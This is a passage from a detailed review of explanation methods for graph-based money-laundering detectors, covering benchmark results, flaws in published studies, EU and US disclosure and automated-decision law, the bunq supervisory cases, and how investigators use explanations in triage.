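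Fidelity measures often failed to detect the planted explanations. On the molecule data, an auditor using Fid₊ would have rejected only 4% to 5% of them, and an auditor using Fid₋ would have rejected 21% to 70%. With a new measure by Azzolin and colleagues, which combines several kinds of alteration, the auditor would have rejected 94% to 97%, but only about half on a simpler artificial data set.

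Azzolin and colleagues did not test SEFraud, the detector that ICBC deployed, but its training with reversed masks would not prevent the trick. With the fee hidden and the interest visible, the classifier would call a launderer innocent, which is what the training rewards. The approval of ICBC's experts does not show that the explanations are correct either, because Azzolin and colleagues were also able to train models to give explanations close to human ones while relying on something else.

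### Known laundering rings

Simulated payments allow a different test because the whole ring is known. Shahbazi and colleagues sampled five laundering payments from each of AMLworld's eight typologies and treated the other payments in the same ring as the correct explanation. They then selected the payments ranked highest by GNNExplainer, those ranked highest by the detector's attention weights, and a random set, each with as many payments as the ring contained.

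They scored each selection by its Jaccard overlap with the ring (shared payments divided by all payments in either set). The table shows the results for their best detector, in percent:

| Typology | Share of ring within reach | GNNExplainer | Attention weights | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-in | 100.0 | 34.8 | 11.6 | 1.1 |
| Fan-out | 100.0 | 16.7 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Gather-scatter | 100.0 | 8.1 | 12.6 | 1.3 |
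| Scatter-gather | 100.0 | 19.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Cycle | 88.0 | 18.3 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Random chain | 53.7 | 48.0 | 38.6 | 1.0 |
| Stack | 24.4 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Average of 35 payments | | 21.4 | 10.5 | 1.0 |

GNNExplainer clearly did better than random choice. The low score for random choice also shows that there were many payments to choose from, unlike in KONTOGRAPH's test of its fast explainer. But on average, only about 31% of the payments GNNExplainer selected belonged to the ring.

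The average also leaves out the hardest cases, bipartite rings. Shahbazi and colleagues dropped these because the detector's receptive field contained no other payment from the ring. Counting them as zero lowers GNNExplainer's average to 18.7%. For the other typologies, they compared the selected payments only with the part of the ring inside the receptive field. In random chains, GNNExplainer found 54% of that part, but it was only about half of the ring, so GNNExplainer found less than a third of the whole ring.

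A low overlap can come from the detector's errors as well as the explainer's, and the test cannot separate the two. Shahbazi and colleagues describe sampling payments that were truly illicit, not payments that the detector had flagged. If the detector scored one of them as innocent, a faithful explanation of that score need not contain the ring. This may be why GNNExplainer's average overlap was only 11.5% and 14.0% on their two weaker detectors, which missed more than half of the laundering.

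The study has several other weaknesses:

- Because the test graph includes later payments, an explanation can list payments made after the one it explains.
- The share of each ring within reach is identical for the two-layer and three-layer detectors. A third layer should normally extend the reach, so the calculation may have used the same number of steps for both.
- Precision and recall should be equal when an explainer selects exactly as many payments as the ring contains and the whole ring is within reach. For fan-in they are 49.1% and 50.8%.
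- Random choice is an easy opponent. In a fan-in, every payment of the ring goes to the same account, so simply selecting other payments to that account might do well. Shahbazi and colleagues did not try this.

### The detector behind the explanations

An explanation is only as useful as the alert it explains, so the detection results matter too. Shahbazi and colleagues compared three GNNs with two tree models on 1,237,769 test payments, of which 2,094 were illicit. The figures are percentages:

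| Detector | PR-AUC | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 18.0 | 23.9 | 20.6 | 28.5 |
| XGBoost | 38.5 | 40.3 | 46.3 | 35.9 |
| GNN, two layers | 25.7 | 31.3 | 31.5 | 31.2 |
| GNN, three wider layers | 34.2 | 40.2 | 38.6 | 41.8 |
| GNN, three wider layers with additions | 64.9 | 68.4 | 63.8 | 69.9 |

The additions are reverse messages, a state for each payment that every layer updates, and numbered labels for an account's payments. Without them, even the larger GNN did worse than XGBoost on PR-AUC. Shahbazi and colleagues credit the additions with the gain of about 31 points, but the last network was also trained with a different loss, which gives more weight to hard cases, so their comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the loss.

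Shahbazi and colleagues report an F1 of 68.4, but the precision and recall beside it give an F1 of 66.7. They also write that the best network was 17.4 points less precise than XGBoost, but their figures show it was 17.4 points more precise. Each F1 uses the threshold that maximizes it on the test data, whereas a bank has to choose its threshold in advance.

The comparison with tree models is more doubtful, because XGBoost received each account's number of payments and average amounts but no counts of cycles or scatter-gathers. When Egressy and colleagues gave XGBoost such graph features, it reached an F1 of 63.2 on the same data set. They split the data differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the result suggests that most of the network's 28-point lead in F1 could disappear if XGBoost had such features.

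The network's score may also be too high, because both its test graph and its account features include later payments. The day number is also an input. The number of payments falls steeply after day 10 of 18, and the illicit share rises from 0.09% in the training period to 0.17% in the test period. If laundering makes up much of the traffic in the last few days, the network could partly be learning to flag payments by their date.

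### A 90% guarantee with 180,000 alerts

Shahbazi and colleagues also tried to tell investigators when to trust a score. Their method, conformal prediction, uses cases with known labels to set cut-offs. For each new payment it returns a set of labels that should include the true one with a chosen probability, here 90%. They set a separate cut-off for each class:

include "illicit" if 1 − score ≤ q₁

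include "normal" if score ≤ q₀

About 90% of the known laundering payments in the validation data satisfy the first condition, and about 90% of the normal ones satisfy the second. A payment can receive one label, both or neither. Shahbazi and colleagues propose sending payments with both labels to a person.

With the paper's best detector, the conformal step gave about 180,000 test payments (14.56%) only the label "illicit". The test set contains only 2,094 illicit payments, so at most one in 86 of these labels can be right. At the threshold used for the F1 score, the same detector raises about 2,300 alerts and catches about 1,465 laundering payments. The conformal step catches about 530 more but raises 178,000 extra alerts.

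The guarantee allows this because 90% coverage of normal payments permits errors on the other 10%, which is 124,000 of the 1.24 million. Shahbazi and colleagues treat an average of one label per payment as nearly ideal and expect it to reduce investigators' work. But that average reflects only how rarely the method left a payment undecided, so the labels could still be wrong. No payment received both labels, so the queue for human review would have been empty.

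Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The reported share of normal payments whose set included "normal" is 88.8%, but only 85.4% of all payments received that label, so the share can be at most about 85.5%. At the 99% target, the reported overall rate is 98.6%, but an average of the two class rates, 97.7% and 97.8%, cannot be higher than both.

### Expert judgment at eBay

Rao and colleagues selected 41 communities from eBay's graph, each surrounding one transaction. Of these transactions, 18 were fraudulent and 23 were legitimate. The communities have 82 edges on average. Five experts rated every node 0, 1 or 2 for its importance to the prediction about the transaction. Rao and colleagues averaged the ratings at the two ends of each edge to get an edge score, then counted how many of the highest-scoring edges an explainer also ranked at the top.

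They also tested measures of centrality, which describe an edge's position in the graph. Degree counts how many other edges an edge touches, and edge betweenness counts how many shortest paths run through it. The table shows the agreement with the experts in percent:

| Ranking method | Top 5 edges | Top 10 | Top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 44.5 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Degree | 46.4 | 71.6 | 92.4 |
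| Edge betweenness | 46.9 | 71.8 | 92.3 |
| Random weights | 12.7 | 45.4 | 79.1 |

The scores for 25 edges are not very informative, because random weights already reach 79%. With five edges, GNNExplainer does far better than chance but no better than the degree baseline. On the fraudulent transactions alone, it matched 41% of the experts' top five edges.

Centrality is computed without the detector, so an edge's degree would stay the same if eBay replaced the detector or if the score were wrong. Degree therefore cannot explain a score. Since centrality matched the experts as well as GNNExplainer did, agreement with experts is poor evidence that an explanation reflects the model.

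The five experts also disagreed with one another, which limits how closely any explainer can match all of them. Agreement between pairs of experts averaged 0.532 and ranged from 0.314 to 0.773, on a scale where random ratings scored about 0.

Rao and colleagues then built a hybrid explainer that adds the two kinds of weight:

hybrid weight = A × centrality + B × GNNExplainer weight

Rao and colleagues chose the parameters A and B for their hybrid of edge betweenness and GNNExplainer on 21 communities and tested it on the other 20. For the top five edges, the better of two versions of the hybrid matched 45.55% of the experts' choices, compared with 45.54% for edge betweenness alone and 44.80% for GNNExplainer. For the top ten, the other version matched 81.1%, compared with 78.2% for betweenness. They conclude that the hybrid beats both of its parts, but with 20 test communities most of the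 differences are too small to support this.

In one of their cases, the explainer highlighted a warehouse address shared by fraudulent and legitimate purchases from many buyers. eBay's experts suggested that some of the apparently legitimate purchases might be unreported frauds, or that fraudsters might have made honest purchases first to build trust. The highlighted edges supported both theories, so the explanation did not show which was correct.

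### Ignoring the direction of payments

Many GNNs and explainers treat every edge as running both ways. In the worked example, the explanation would then show that A and B are linked to the same three intermediaries, but it could not show which of them sent the money.

Sun, Li and Dong (2025), in *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations*, measured how much ignoring edge directions harms explanations on artificial graphs where the direction of certain edges matters. They scored each explainer by ROC-AUC, which here measures how well its weights separate the edges of the correct explanation from the rest. Keeping the directions raised GNNExplainer's score from 0.793 to 0.914 and PGExplainer's from 0.778 to 0.905. On ordinary test graphs, where direction is irrelevant, keeping them made almost no difference.

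Sun and colleagues use money laundering as their motivating example but tested no payment data. Their real graphs contain paper citations and Amazon products. The correct explanations for these graphs are unknown, so they measured fidelity instead. Their printed formula for Fid₊ subtracts the score on the full graph from the score on the explanation alone, which is the usual Fid₋ with the sign reversed. This makes their fidelity figures hard to compare with those in other papers.

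Reverse message passing complicates tests of an explanation because an explainer may weight a payment's forward and reverse messages separately. If a test deletes only one of them, the payment still influences the score. When Di Mauro and colleagues treated the two directions of each edge as one unit, one of their 11 results changed from no clear effect to a clear one.

### Explanations that change from run to run

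GNNExplainer starts from random weights, so two runs on the same alert can give different explanations. Di Mauro and colleagues ran it five times on each graph, with 100 rounds of optimization per run, and the resulting rankings were often only weakly correlated. In a separate trial, they found no reliable convergence even after 1,600 rounds. Shahbazi and colleagues used 100 rounds and do not report whether repeated runs agreed.

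Built-in explanations can also change when the model runs again on the part of the graph that it highlighted, a check described in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026). If that part contained all the evidence, the second explanation should match the first, but existing models often give a different one. Most of the changes affect unimportant edges, while important edges stay fairly stable, at least on data where people have marked the correct explanation.

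Small changes in the graph can also alter an explanation while the score stays the same. In the worked example, deleting payments one at a time ranks M1's transfer to B first, only because M1 also received a salary. If the employer had paid M2 instead, B's score would still be 0.65, but M2's transfer would rank first. An explanation limited to one payment would then direct the investigator to M2 instead of M1, because of a salary payment unrelated to the ring.

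A bank can reduce the randomness by running the search several times and reporting only the payments that keep appearing. At 7 seconds per run, five runs for each of 200 daily alerts would take just under two hours. Fixing the random starting point would let the bank reproduce an old explanation, but it would hide the disagreement between runs without reducing it.

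## What regulators and courts require

A bank may have to explain an alert to the financial intelligence unit, the customer and its supervisor. Each has different legal rights, and the law forbids the bank from telling the customer some of what it must tell the other two. The rules described here don't require a particular explanation method, such as edge masks or Shapley values. Whether a list of weighted payments is an adequate explanation therefore depends on who receives it.

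### Reports to the financial intelligence unit

The European Union has adopted a single Anti-Money Laundering Regulation that takes effect on 10 July 2027. Until then, banks follow national laws based on EU directives. According to International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026), these laws are fragmented and leave gaps in supervision that criminals can exploit.

Article 69 of the new regulation requires a bank to file a report when it knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect that money comes from crime, whatever the amount. It lists possible grounds for suspicion, including the customer and the people they deal with, the size and pattern of the payments, the links between payments, where the money came from and where it went, and whether the activity fits what the bank knows about the customer.

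US banks must report a transaction when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that it involves criminal proceeds, is designed to evade reporting rules, or has no apparent lawful purpose and is out of character for the customer. FinCEN, the US financial intelligence unit, expects the written part of the report to cover who did what, when, where and how, and why the bank finds it suspicious.

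For B, the six large transfers supply most of these facts, including the accounts, dates, amounts and route, but not the reason for suspicion. An investigator would have to add that each intermediary passed on almost all of the money within a day and kept 200 euros, that A's account was new, and that B had no known business that would explain the income. The weights don't help, because the financial intelligence unit doesn't need to know that M1's transfer mattered slightly more to the bank's model than M2's. A list of weighted payments is therefore a good starting point for a report, but it doesn't meet the standard without an investigator's reasoning.

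Banks can take vocabulary for that reasoning from the annexes to the EU regulation, which list signs of higher risk that banks must consider when deciding how closely to check a customer. These include payments from unknown or unassociated third parties, businesses that handle a lot of cash, and company structures that are more complex than the business needs. A readable feature such as the number of unrelated payers is easy to describe in these terms, unlike a number from an account's stored vector.

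A person's judgment also determines when the report is due. Dutch law requires a bank to report an unusual transaction promptly once it knows that the transaction is unusual. According to Affourtit's case note on a Rotterdam court ruling, the bank knows this once the first handler or compliance officer judges that there is reason to suspect a link to laundering. On this reading, a score of 0.65 does not trigger the deadline, so a bank has time to run a slow explanation overnight. But once an investigator has read that B's money came from a new account through three intermediaries, the bank will struggle to argue that nobody had reason to suspect anything.

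### What customers can demand under data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions, for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises, all require safeguards. Article 15 lets people find out whether they have been subject to such a decision and obtain meaningful information about the logic involved.

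Closing someone's account is clearly significant, but blocking one payment may not be. If a bank's system stops M3's transfer to B within the ten seconds allowed for instant payments, no person has taken part in the decision, but how much this affects M3 depends on whether the money was for rent or for a bicycle.

A December 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union makes it harder for banks to argue that Article 22 rarely applies to alerts because an investigator makes the final decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The German Federal Court of Justice had reached a different conclusion in 2014 under older law. According to CIPL (2024), a data policy think tank, the German judges reasoned that the automated part only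 prepared data for a person who made the decision, and that the scoring formulas were trade secrets.

If investigators close the account after almost every alert without looking further, the score in effect makes the decision, as a credit score does when a lender almost always follows it. Most laundering alerts are false, so investigators who check them properly will often overrule the detector. A bank could use its record of overruled alerts as evidence that people make the decisions.

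In February 2025 the same court ruled on how much a company has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to Malta's data protection authority (IDPC, 2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand the decision and challenge it. The person is entitled to know the procedure and principles that the company applied (Data Protection Report, *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI*, 2025).

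The court also held that handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might tell the person how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. When a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or someone else's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

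A list of weighted payments falls short of this standard because it shows which data the bank used but not how. A counterfactual such as "if any one of these six transfers had not been made, the system would not have flagged your account" would come closer.

However, both have a problem with other people's data. B took part in only three of the six transfers. The other three are payments from A to the intermediaries, and the age of A's account is information about A. If the bank leaves this out, it can show B only the transfers into B's own account, which the toy detector scores at 0.09. An explanation that protected A's privacy would therefore leave out most of what caused the alert. This difficulty is specific to graph detectors and does not arise with a credit score based on the applicant's own income and debts.

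Hamburg's data protection commissioner enforced these rights in 2025 by fining a financial company 492,000 euros for rejecting credit card applications by algorithm, without human review, and then failing to give the applicants sufficient reasons (Clyde & Co, *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000*, 2025). Consumer groups want stronger rights. The European consumer federation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge an unfair or wrong decision if they don't know why a company made it.

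### Automated decisions in the new EU regulation

From July 2027, the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will have its own rules on automated decisions, set out in the EU's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024). Banks may base decisions on automated processes, including AI systems, under three conditions:

- The system uses only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence, meaning the checks that banks make on their customers.
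- A person takes a meaningful part in any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, or to check a customer more or less closely.
- The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, "except in relation to a report" to the financial intelligence unit.

The condition on data could limit which data graph detectors can use. Customer due diligence includes monitoring payments, so a bank's own payment records probably meet the condition. Device data from an outside vendor and payments pooled with other banks may not, although pooling improved detection in simulations by Altman and colleagues.

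The condition on human involvement does not cover every blocked transfer. In the regulation, an occasional transaction is one outside an ongoing customer relationship, such as a one-off money transfer at a counter. M3 has an account, so a decision to block M3's transfer is not on the list, and the regulation does not require a person to review it. This fits the ten-second limit on instant payments, which leaves no time for a review. M3 could still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR if the effect of the block was serious enough.

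Closing B's account is on the list. The investigator who reviews the case must be able to judge whether the decision is accurate and appropriate, so they need more than the score. A list of weighted payments would help, provided that the investigator can also see the other payments, such as salary or rent, that might make the account look ordinary.

### The ban on telling the customer

The right to an explanation conflicts with one of the oldest rules against money laundering. A bank that tells a customer about a suspicion gives them time to move the money, which is known as tipping off. The EU's *Article 73 Prohibition of disclosure* (2024) forbids banks and their staff to tell the customer or most other people that:

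- the bank is assessing, or has assessed, transactions for suspicion
- it has sent information to the financial intelligence unit, or will do so
- an analysis of possible money laundering is under way or may follow.

The ban extends to the bank's assessment of transactions. If an investigator opens the alert on B and decides that the transfers were innocent, the bank still may not tell B that it assessed them. US law also forbids a bank to tell the people involved in a transaction that the bank has reported it.

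The exception in Article 76 is narrower, because it mentions only reports. Suppose the bank assesses B's payments, decides not to file a report, but closes the account anyway. Article 76 then appears to entitle B to an explanation of the closure, while Article 73 prevents the bank from mentioning the assessment that led to it. Read together, the two articles seem to allow the following:

| Person | What the bank did | What the bank can tell them |
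|---|---|---|
| Cardholder | Stopped a purchase as suspected card theft | The reason for the block, unless the bank is also assessing the payment for laundering |
| M3 | Blocked the transfer to B as suspected laundering | That it refused the transfer, but not that it suspects laundering |
| B | Raised an alert, then cleared it | Nothing about the alert |
| B | Filed a report and closed the account | Reasons for the closure that do not reveal the report or the assessment |
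| Supervisor | Any of these | Everything, because the ban does not apply to disclosures to the authorities |

In the case of the closed account, the bank could ask B to show where the 26,400 euros came from, as part of its normal duty to check customers. If B gives no credible answer, the bank can give that as its reason for closing the account. This is honest only if B's answer influenced the decision. Otherwise, B would challenge a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the closure.

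Banks already give reasons in general terms. In March 2026, Kifid, the Dutch complaints body for financial services, ruled that the online bank bunq was allowed to close a customer's account because of the customer's crypto investments and signs of improper use of the account (Kifid, 2026). In the summary of the ruling, neither reason refers to particular payments or to a score.

The ban also affects which kind of explanation a bank can use. A counterfactual is probably the best kind for a customer who wants to challenge a decision, and the European court pointed in that direction. But it would also show a launderer how to avoid detection. B would learn that the same detector would have raised no alert with two intermediaries instead of three. Banks therefore have a reason to keep even fraud explanations vague, though in ordinary fraud cases they can't rely on a ban on disclosure to refuse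 a customer who insists on an answer.

Article 73 lets banks that take part in the same transaction share their suspicions with each other, if they are in the EU or a country with equivalent rules and are bound by secrecy and data protection. B's bank could therefore discuss M3's transfer with M3's bank. This exception does not cover A's bank if it is a third bank, because it took no part in that transfer, even though the trail leads to A. Article 75 separately provides for partnerships in which institutions share information more widely.

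### The EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), people can also ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the main elements of that decision. The right applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

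Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, with an explicit exception for those that detect financial fraud. It does not mention money-laundering detection by banks. A bank's fraud or laundering detector therefore normally falls outside Article 86. But if the bank also used the detector's score to refuse loans, that use could count as credit scoring and bring the system under Annex III.

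Even for systems on its high-risk list, the EU's AI Act (2024) allows other laws to make exceptions to the right to an explanation, and the ban on tipping off would be one. The right also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, and Article 76 of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation already does so for decisions about laundering.

The rules on Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The delay matters to lenders but does not affect a detector that the rules do not cover.

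### What bank supervisors expect

In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, the best-known guidance on how banks should manage their models. A 2021 statement covered its use for anti-money-laundering systems. US agencies replaced both documents on 17 April 2026, so banks that still cite SR 11-7 to justify a particular explanation method are relying on outdated guidance.

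The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) contains no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for failing to follow it. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the same change to the banks it supervises.

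The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method, and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A rule that flags any account paid by three new accounts in one day is probably outside the definition, while gradient-boosted trees and GNNs are inside it. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier, so a laundering detector needs closer checks than a model that predicts which customers will open an email.

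The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review of the model by independent experts with enough influence to force changes. They should test whether its design is sound, compare its output with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it. The guidance recommends testing on data from a later period than the training data. A test graph that includes payments made after the one being scored, like those used by Shahbazi and colleagues and by Egressy and colleagues, would not properly meet this recommendation. Comparing output with outcomes is hard for laundering because most of it is never detected.

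To check the design of a complex model, the guidance suggests "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" as alternatives to reviewing the theory, so explanations are only one option. A bank could satisfy the guidance by carefully comparing its GNN with a set of decision trees, without producing any lists of weighted payments. A supervisor reviewing the whole model would have little use for such lists anyway, unless the bank combined them across thousands of alerts.

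The guidance covers the detector behind a suspicious activity report but not generative or agentic AI, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving. A bank that uses a language model to write the report's text has to set its own controls for that step.

Few other countries have published comparable guidance. For their 2025 paper *Managing explanations*, written at the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues reviewed model-risk guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a couple of the guidelines explicitly mention explainability, though it is implicit in many of the other requirements. In the Emirates, a bank that does not fully understand a model from an outside supplier must treat it as unfit for use, whereas Japan's guidelines accept a review of such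 models based on the best information available.

The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets international standards on money laundering, requires countries to make banks report suspicions and to ban tipping off, but its recommendations contain no test that an explanation has to pass. Its 2021 report on new technologies describes the difficulty of explaining these technologies' results as an obstacle to adopting them.

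### bunq and the Dutch central bank

One of the few court cases about a bank's use of data analysis against money laundering is a Dutch case involving the bank bunq. When a customer signed up, bunq assigned them a standard profile instead of asking what the account was for. A regular user, for example, was aged 18 to 60, made up to 150 payments a month and held at most 10,000 euros. bunq set these limits by analysing customer data and using AI, and most of its customers stayed within them.

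The central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), objected that assigning everyone the same profile did not establish the purpose of each account. In 2019 it formally instructed bunq to change its methods, and bunq went to court. On 18 October 2022 the country's highest economic administrative court ruled that the law does not prescribe a method for establishing an account's purpose (Allen & Overy, *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*). The court allowed bunq to work out the purpose from its profiles and monitor payments on that basis.

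DNB had the burden of proof. According to the technology magazine Computable, it could not explain why bunq had to question business customers directly about the services they used, or show that the information from data analysis was inadequate for checking private customers.

Both sides presented the ruling as a success. bunq (2022) called it a landmark case for modern technology in the fight against money laundering. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) emphasised the violations the court had confirmed, which concerned the source of customers' money, the owners behind companies, and politically exposed persons (people in prominent public positions, who need extra checks). Both accounts are accurate, but the ruling gives little support for using detectors whose alerts can't be explained. The dispute was about how a bank gets to know its customers, and the profile consisted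 of limits that anyone can read, so the court did not have to decide whether a bank can act on a score it can't explain.

DNB, the Dutch central bank, fined bunq 2.6 million euros for inadequate monitoring of customers between January 2021 and May 2022 (*Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V*, 2025). DNB had requested the files of 26 high-risk customers, 15 private and 11 business, and later asked for ten more. It told bunq that the files lacked the rationale behind each alert, the grounds on which staff had closed it, and any visible follow-up after a report to the financial intelligence unit.

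The decision describes four of the files in detail. Staff had often closed alerts as "not unusual" without giving reasons, or with reasons DNB could not follow. When they investigated further, they looked almost only at the payment that had raised the alert, not at the customer as a whole. DNB also found that the choice of which payments to report was too arbitrary.

A list of weighted payments would have filled only the first of the three gaps. It would also have been of limited use in one of the four cases, which involved a flower trader with expected payments, according to its profile, of 20,000 to 40,000 euros a month. When bunq asked for an explanation after many alerts, the trader said it expected a much higher turnover, and an analyst accepted its documents and closed the matter. DNB pointed out that the trader had named suppliers in Kenya, Ecuador, Colombia and Israel, but its account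 showed no payments to any of these countries. An edge mask can give weights only to payments that exist, so it cannot show an investigator that expected payments are missing. A readable feature that compares a customer's stated business with its actual payments could.

bunq objected to the fine, and DNB's *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025) rejected the objection in October 2025. According to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025), bunq could still take the decision to court. So no judge had reviewed DNB's view of what an alert file must contain when DNB last updated that page, in December 2025.

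### Should regulators accept less explanation?

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish interpretability, where a person can understand how a model works inside, from explainability, where a person can be told why it produced a particular output. Existing guidelines rate complex models as riskier and set stricter requirements for riskier models. They note that explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it. If applied strictly, the guidelines could rule out deep neural networks.

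They also doubt that explanation methods can solve this problem, partly because explanations can fail to match the model, change a lot after small changes in the data, or look plausible but mislead. There is also no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. Tests on payment graphs have found each of these weaknesses.

Their proposal is that regulators could allow a complex model that does not fully meet the standard for explanations if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. The shortfall in explanation would have to be limited, and the bank would need safeguards such as:

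- frequent tests, including by outsiders, of whether the model gives stable and repeatable results
- continuous monitoring, better data management and more human oversight
- automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme situations, and readiness to withdraw it quickly.

The paper suggests tighter limits for models that determine how much capital a bank must hold. It presents its authors' own views and deals mainly with lending, insurance and capital, not money laundering.

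A GNN for detecting laundering would be unlikely to qualify for the exception on current evidence, because its lead over decision trees was uneven in the tests described earlier. To use the exception, a bank would have to show a clear advantage on its own payments.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop trying to explain black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. If an explanation agreed with the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and users can't tell which. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite her work as evidence that methods such as SHAP can misrepresent a model.

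Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are less accurate. She argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data are carefully prepared and consist of meaningful features. For example, a model with a few short rules about age and past offences predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used by US courts. She proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. *Explainable AI Policy*, by Witzel, Gonnet and Snider, also calls on policymakers to challenge post-hoc explanations.

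Her first argument applies only partly to payment graphs. It fits methods that replace the detector with a simpler imitation, but GNNExplainer and counterfactual searches run the detector itself on fewer payments. Their errors have other causes, such as random starting points and graphs unlike any in the training data. Her practical conclusion still holds, because knowing the causes doesn't help an investigator who can't tell a good explanation from a bad one.

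The accuracy argument is harder to settle. Graph features such as fan-in are meaningful, but the gradient-boosted trees that use them are not interpretable in Rudin's sense either. Among the detectors described earlier, the smurfing score of Deprez and colleagues comes closest to her ideal, but on its own it did poorly at finding laundering in general. A small model with several well-chosen features might do far better.

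Both approaches would require a bank to compare its black box with a simpler model before using the black box. Rudin expects the simpler model to match the black box in most cases, while Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want a rule for the cases in which it does not.

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors has reportedly suggested a compromise in which insurers use complex models only to challenge and refine traditional ones. A bank could do the same by raising alerts with a small model built on readable features and running a GNN in the background on the same payments. Staff would study the cases that only the GNN flagged and turn what they learned into new features. Every alert would then have a reason an investigator could check, but some laundering would go through while staff were still working out what the GNN had found.

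## How investigators and supervisors have used explanations

*A Graph-Based Deep Learning Model for the Anti-Money Laundering Task* (Bakhshinejad, Nguyen and colleagues) describes three stages that an alert usually passes through inside a bank. Investigators first quickly separate false positives from suspicious cases, then examine the suspicious cases in depth, and finally report those that still look suspicious. Explanations could help at every stage, but few trials with working analysts have tested this, and the main ones tested explanations of decision trees, not GNNs.

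### One alert from triage to the stored record

Suppose one bank holds all the accounts in the worked example. M3's transfer brings B's score to 0.65, and the alert enters the queue.

The first step is triage, which *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes as a choice between closing the alert as harmless, watching the account for longer, and escalating the alert to a full case. Public data on how long triage takes are scarce. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on instant payments, assumes a median of six minutes per case but cites no public source.

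An investigator who has only a few minutes can use one or two readable reasons, such as "three accounts each paid B 8,800 euros today, and each had received 9,000 euros the day before", but would not have time to read a drawing of the whole neighbourhood.

The drawing becomes useful once the investigator opens a case. The screen should show the six large transfers with their amounts, dates and directions, and the age of A's account. An edge mask can select those transfers. Without it, the investigator would have to search about 50 payments by hand across M1, M2 and M3, assuming the AMLworld average of 17 payments per account. The screen should also show what the mask left out, such as M1's salary, because a person with a regular job may be a recruited mule and not the organiser.

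The investigator then looks for an innocent explanation. As part of its ordinary customer checks, the bank asks B about the money, and B answers that three friends were repaying loans. That would explain the three transfers into B, but not why all three friends had received the money from A a day earlier, so the payments from A matter most to the decision. The investigator can also use the counterfactual that removing any one of the six transfers clears the alert. If M1's payment turns out to be rent, the detector no longer supports the case, and the investigator has to decide whether the other two transfers are suspicious on their own.

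The text of the suspicious activity report leaves out the weights and scores. For B it might read: "On day 1, A, whose account was less than a month old, sent 9,000 euros to each of three customers. On day 2, each of them sent 8,800 euros to B and kept 200. B said that three friends were repaying loans, but could not explain why all the money came from A."

Finally, the bank stores what the model used, the explanation the investigator saw and the investigator's reasons. If someone later alters the log in Abolfadl's system, a check finds the first damaged entry, and the bank can still rely on everything before it. The investigator's reasons matter just as much to a supervisor, since the Dutch central bank's complaint about bunq's files was partly that staff had closed alerts without giving reasons.

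### Sorting the alerts that rules raise

Many banks still use fixed rules to raise alerts, and most of those alerts are false. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) cites false-positive rates of 95% to 98%. It describes a triage model that scores each alert the rules raise, using features of the customer and the surrounding graph. On data from a real bank, the model removed 80% of the false alerts and kept more than 90% of the true ones.

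Out of 1,000 alerts, 50 of them true, the model would pass on 190 false alerts and at least 45 true ones. Investigators would read about 235 cases, of which 19% would be true, compared with 5% without the model. The model would also drop up to five real cases that the rules had caught. A supervisor would want to know why the bank closed some 765 alerts unread, so this design needs explanations for low scores as well as high ones. Most explanation methods for payment graphs, however, aim to show why an account looks suspicious.

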